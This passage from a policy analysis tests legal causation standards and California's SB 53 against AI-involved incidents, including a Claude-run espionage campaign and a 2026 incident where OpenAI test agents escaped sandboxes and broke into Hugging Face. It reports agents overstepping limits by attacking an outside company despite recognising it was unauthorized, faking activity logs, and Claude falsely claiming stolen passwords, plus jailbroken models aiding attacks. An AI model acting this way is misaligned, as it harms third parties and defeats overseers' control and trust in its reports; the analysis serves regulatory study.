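Suppose he had an 80% chance of success with ChatGPT, 80% with another chatbot and 76% without any AI, since a trained soldier could have looked up most of the same facts. The probability of causation is then 5% compared with no AI and zero compared with the next-best model. ChatGPT made success 1.05 times as likely as it would have been without AI, which is far below the cut-off for uplift.

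The substantial-factor entry is a closer call. Police have described what he asked but have not shown that any answer changed what he built, so the best entry is "probably not". SB 53 would not cover the incident even if the answers had mattered a great deal. Its weapons clause lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not ordinary explosives, and seven minor injuries are far below its threshold.

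### An espionage campaign run with Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

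People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, mostly with publicly available tools. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

A success rate of 15% per target would fit "a handful" out of 30. Suppose that without AI the group had enough staff to attack only 18 of the 30 targets in the same weeks, at the same success rate. Its average success rate over all 30 would then be 9%, and the probability of causation would be 40%. Claude would therefore narrowly fail the but-for test when the comparison is with no AI. The estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work doesn't change this, because a professional team could have done much of that work itself, more slowly.

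Suppose the next-best model would have given the group a 13.5% success rate. The probability of causation would then be only 10%. That assumption is plausible because Anthropic thinks the case probably reflects how attackers use other frontier models. Claude still made success 1.67 times as likely as it would have been without AI, so it passes the uplift test. It was also clearly a substantial factor, since it carried out most of the intrusions.

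The campaign does not meet SB 53's threshold because Anthropic reports no deaths and no damage near that scale. It might also fall outside the law's list, which covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. People spent two to 20 minutes reviewing some stages that took Claude hours, and a court could reasonably call that either meaningful oversight or a formality.

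### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work and put the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The models, running as many separate agents, left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

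OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, and that no human directed these actions. An unreleased research model drove most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part. The updated version of OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) adds that the models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

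The damage at Hugging Face seems to have been modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company did not know at the time which model was behind the attack, so it could not have applied any causal test to a particular developer until OpenAI came forward five days later.

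The but-for test is easy to apply when the comparison is with no AI. There would have been no agents to break in, so the probability of causation is 100%. A comparison with the next-best model is harder to define because no attacker was choosing a tool. The closest equivalent is to run the same test with another developer's best model. If OpenAI's models had a 50% chance of breaking into an outside company and the other developer's model had a 15% chance, the probability of causation is 70%.

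The models were a substantial factor because they carried out the whole attack. The material uplift standard doesn't apply, because it measures how much a model helps a person who is trying to do harm, and nobody was trying to harm Hugging Face. The incident fits two entries on SB 53's list, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control, except that the harm was too small.

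### Two constructed incidents

In the first hypothetical incident, a software firm sells a programming assistant built on a developer's model. The firm switches off the developer's filter for attack code because customers complain about false alarms. A thief then uses the assistant to write a program that locks a payroll company's records, and the payroll company loses $40 million.

Suppose the thief had a 20% chance of success with the unfiltered assistant, 4% without AI and 12% with the next-best model, whose filter would have blocked some of his requests. The probability of causation is then 80% compared with no AI and 40% compared with the next-best model. The assistant was a substantial factor because it wrote the program, and it raised his chances fivefold over having no AI. SB 53 would not cover the attack, because its list does not include cyber weapons, the thief was in charge throughout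 and the loss was too small.

If the but-for test takes rival models into account, it gives the same result for the firm's decision to switch off the filter as for the model. Had the filter stopped the thief, he would have used the next-best model and had a 12% chance of success, so the probability that switching off the filter caused the attack is also 40%. Under the test, neither the model nor the missing filter would count as a cause of the attack, although both plainly played a part in it.

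The second hypothetical incident is a chemical attack that kills 80 people. The plotter, who has a basic science degree, downloaded an open-weight model that someone else had fine-tuned until it stopped refusing requests. The model gave him expert-level help with the weapon. Suppose his chance of success was 4% with this model, 0.5% without AI, and 3% with another open-weight model altered in the same way.

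The model raised his chances eightfold compared with no AI, so the probability of causation is 87.5% against that baseline but only 25% against the next-best model. The model was also a substantial factor. This is the only one of the five incidents that SB 53's definition covers, since it involves expert-level help with a listed weapon and more than 50 deaths. The definition still applies despite the fine-tuning, because making a model available for others to modify counts as deploying it.

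### How many incidents each test admits

The second column gives the assumed chances of success with the model, without AI and with the next-best model.

| Incident | Assumed chances | But-for, no AI | But-for, next-best model | Substantial factor | Material uplift | "Materially contribute", with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | 80%, 76%, 80% | No (5%) | No (0%) | Probably not | No (1.05 times) | No |
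| Claude espionage | 15%, 9%, 13.5% | No (40%) | No (10%) | Yes | Yes (1.67 times) | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | 50%, 0%, 15% | Yes (100%) | Yes (70%) | Yes | No answer | No |
| Filter switched off (constructed) | 20%, 4%, 12% | Yes (80%) | No (40%) | Yes | Yes (5 times) | No |
| Open-weight chemical attack (constructed) | 4%, 0.5%, 3% | Yes (87.5%) | No (25%) | Yes | Yes (8 times) | Yes |
| **Incidents admitted** | | **3** | **1** | **4** | **3** | **1** |

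No incident passes every test, and only the Las Vegas explosion fails them all. Three incidents pass the but-for test against no AI, and three pass the uplift test. The Hugging Face break-in passes this but-for test but fails the uplift test, and the reverse is true of the espionage campaign.

The two strictest tests also have no incidents in common. When the comparison is with the next-best model, the but-for test covers only the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt, while SB 53 covers only an attack that killed 80 people. A regulator would find it hard to defend the but-for result in public, although it follows from the assumption that the plotter would have done nearly as well with another model.

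### Which assumptions change the result

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | Entry that changes | New count |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, the spies could have attacked only 10 of the 30 targets | Espionage, but-for against no AI: 40% becomes 67% | 4 instead of 3 |
| The chemical plotter was a trained chemist with a 3% chance without AI | Chemical attack, but-for against no AI: 87.5% becomes 25%; uplift: 8 times becomes 1.33 | 2 instead of 3 for both tests |
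| The substitute model had a 30% chance of breaking into an outside company | Hugging Face, next-best model: 70% becomes 40% | 0 instead of 1 |
| The next-best model would have given the thief only an 8% chance | Filter, next-best model: 40% becomes 60% | 2 instead of 1 |
| The next-best open-weight model would have given the plotter only a 1.5% chance | Chemical attack, next-best model: 25% becomes 62.5% | 2 instead of 1 |
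| Uplift requires a doubling | Espionage fails | 2 instead of 3 |
| Uplift requires a rise of ten percentage points | Espionage and the chemical attack fail | 1 instead of 3 |
| Chat records show that Livelsberger built his device using ChatGPT's answers | Las Vegas passes as a substantial factor | 5 instead of 4 |
| Prompt treatment limits the chemical attack to 12 deaths and few serious injuries | Chemical attack fails SB 53's threshold | 0 instead of 1 |

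The substantial-factor test is the most stable standard because it doesn't depend on any of the probabilities, but nearly every incident would meet it. Depending on what the records showed, that could include an explosion that would almost certainly have happened without ChatGPT.

For the next-best-model column, evidence from 2026 suggests that close substitutes are common. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that government investigators posing as members of the public got help from four leading chatbots in planning a bombing meant to kill many people and an assault on the power grid. If a real plotter had used one of the four, its developer could have pointed to the other three as substitutes. The exercise is much weaker evidence about the no-AI column, because help with a plan may add little to what a search engine offers.

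The no-AI results depend mainly on the attacker's skill, and the 2025 espionage campaign may already be a poor guide to how skilled attackers are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes campaigns against many victims run by lone individuals and criminals as well as state groups. The company says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, an affiliate of a criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

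That case is arguably more informative than the espionage campaign, because the attackers seem to have had fewer people who could do the work without AI. If they would have succeeded against 15% of their targets with AI and 2% without it, rather than 9%, the probability of causation would be 87%. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm done with AI, but it does not publish an estimate of what these attackers would have achieved without it.

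The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos. If a regulator attributed such an attack to "Claude" and reopened the newest model's license, it would be reviewing a model the attackers had not used.

### What the size threshold excludes

Only one of the five incidents qualifies under SB 53. The law's definition has three parts that can each exclude an incident, and its causal phrase is not what excludes the other four.

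| Incident | Material contribution? | Act on the list? | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion | Probably not | No | No |
| Claude espionage | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Yes | No |
| Filter switched off (constructed) | Yes | No | No |
| Open-weight chemical attack (constructed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If California deleted the causal requirement, the count would stay at one, because the only incident that fails it also fails the other two parts. Deleting the size threshold would add the Hugging Face break-in and perhaps the espionage campaign. Deleting only the list of acts would change nothing, but deleting both the list and the threshold would raise the count to four. For most of these incidents, the result would be the same however "materially" is interpreted.

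Lowering the threshold to a single death would not help much either. Nobody died in three of the five incidents, and the explosion in Las Vegas did not cause the one death there. Among the real incidents, the two cyberattacks would reopen a license only under a threshold that counts intrusions or loss of control.

The law can also fail to cover a deadly incident, such as the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. The shooter killed eight people, below the threshold of more than 50, and a shooting by a person is not on the law's list. No one can yet defensibly estimate how much ChatGPT raised her chance of carrying out the attack, so a regulator can learn more from the case about how OpenAI handled a known risk than about any of the causal tests.

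SB 53 also does not combine deaths from separate incidents. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026), a Czech news article, reports that Tech Against Terrorism has counted over 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. All of these cases could fall outside a law that considers each incident separately.

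At a hearing in August, an official from the California governor's emergency office said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, since SB 1047 would have required reports of some incidents that hurt nobody but raised the risk of a critical harm.

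In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the elements of SB 53's deception category, the only category that requires no injury. They find it arguable that the models used deception and that the test was not designed to elicit it. They think the hardest element to satisfy is that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the incident caused no physical injury and little financial loss.

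Their article appeared in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local later reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the deception element much easier to satisfy, but the catastrophic-risk element is still unresolved. Officials might cite OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot", but developers would then learn to describe their incidents more blandly.

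A size threshold keeps officials from being overwhelmed by minor reports, but the size of a harm depends partly on luck. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A regulator trying to predict the next incident can't take much reassurance from the fact that this one happened to reach a company with good security staff.

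### What remains in dispute when there is no criminal

The Hugging Face break-in is the only one of the five incidents in which the developer can't point to someone who wanted to do harm. OpenAI was both the model's developer and its user. Yet people still disagree about what caused the break-in and whether OpenAI should answer for it.

One disagreement is whether the fault lay in the model or in the task. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." His comment appeared in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) the day after OpenAI's first disclosure. OpenAI's fuller account in August makes his description look incomplete. Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and carried on, while others refused to take part. Some stopped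 working on their own tasks and began collecting access for the group.

The answer matters to a regulator because the remedy depends on it. If the model was the problem, officials would want to know whether the version customers use has the same tendencies. If the test was the problem, they would want OpenAI to change how it runs tests.

OpenAI's account supports both explanations. During one training run, the agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and the training then reinforced this behavior. But the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained it.

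A second disagreement is over what would have happened with working safeguards. OpenAI found that its normal product setup can reduce a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold, but this does not prove that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, about seven would still have joined. Seven agents might never have built up the cooperation that made the attack possible, or one capable agent might have been enough.

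The monitoring evidence seems stronger. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an investigator can treat the missing monitor as a but-for cause only by assuming that somebody would have acted on the alert. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the company responded to a related outage by repairing the affected server and resuming the tests. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. An alert that explained the danger might have changed their decision, but the company's record that summer makes this uncertain.

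On November 16, after the Hugging Face hack, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and asked a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). But Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was hard to imagine OpenAI had expected its agents to escape.

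Both could be right, because OpenAI could have foreseen an escape in general without foreseeing this particular one. If the Restatement's approach to crimes by other people is a guide, what matters is the general kind of risk, and testing a model's ability to hack carries the obvious risk that it will hack something. The late-May warning also helps the state. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That would help too, if the state can prove it and show that enough of those cases came before July.

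OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This raises the substitution problem again, this time without an attacker. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That supports requiring better containment from every developer, but it does not excuse OpenAI's handling of its own warnings. For the substitution argument to hold, another developer would have to reproduce the whole chain of events, including the decision to resume testing, and not just build an agent capable of escaping.

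Outsiders also have limited means of checking OpenAI's account. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior with the company's permission, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded. Most of the public evidence about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, whose license would be under review.

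It is unclear which license a regulator would reopen. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so a law that licensed only released models would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the main break-in would probably have happened without it. Sol's agents did copy some of the private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and a regulator could find that Sol caused this smaller harm. The regulator would then have to decide whether that harm justified reopening Sol's license, given that OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test that are in place when customers use Sol.
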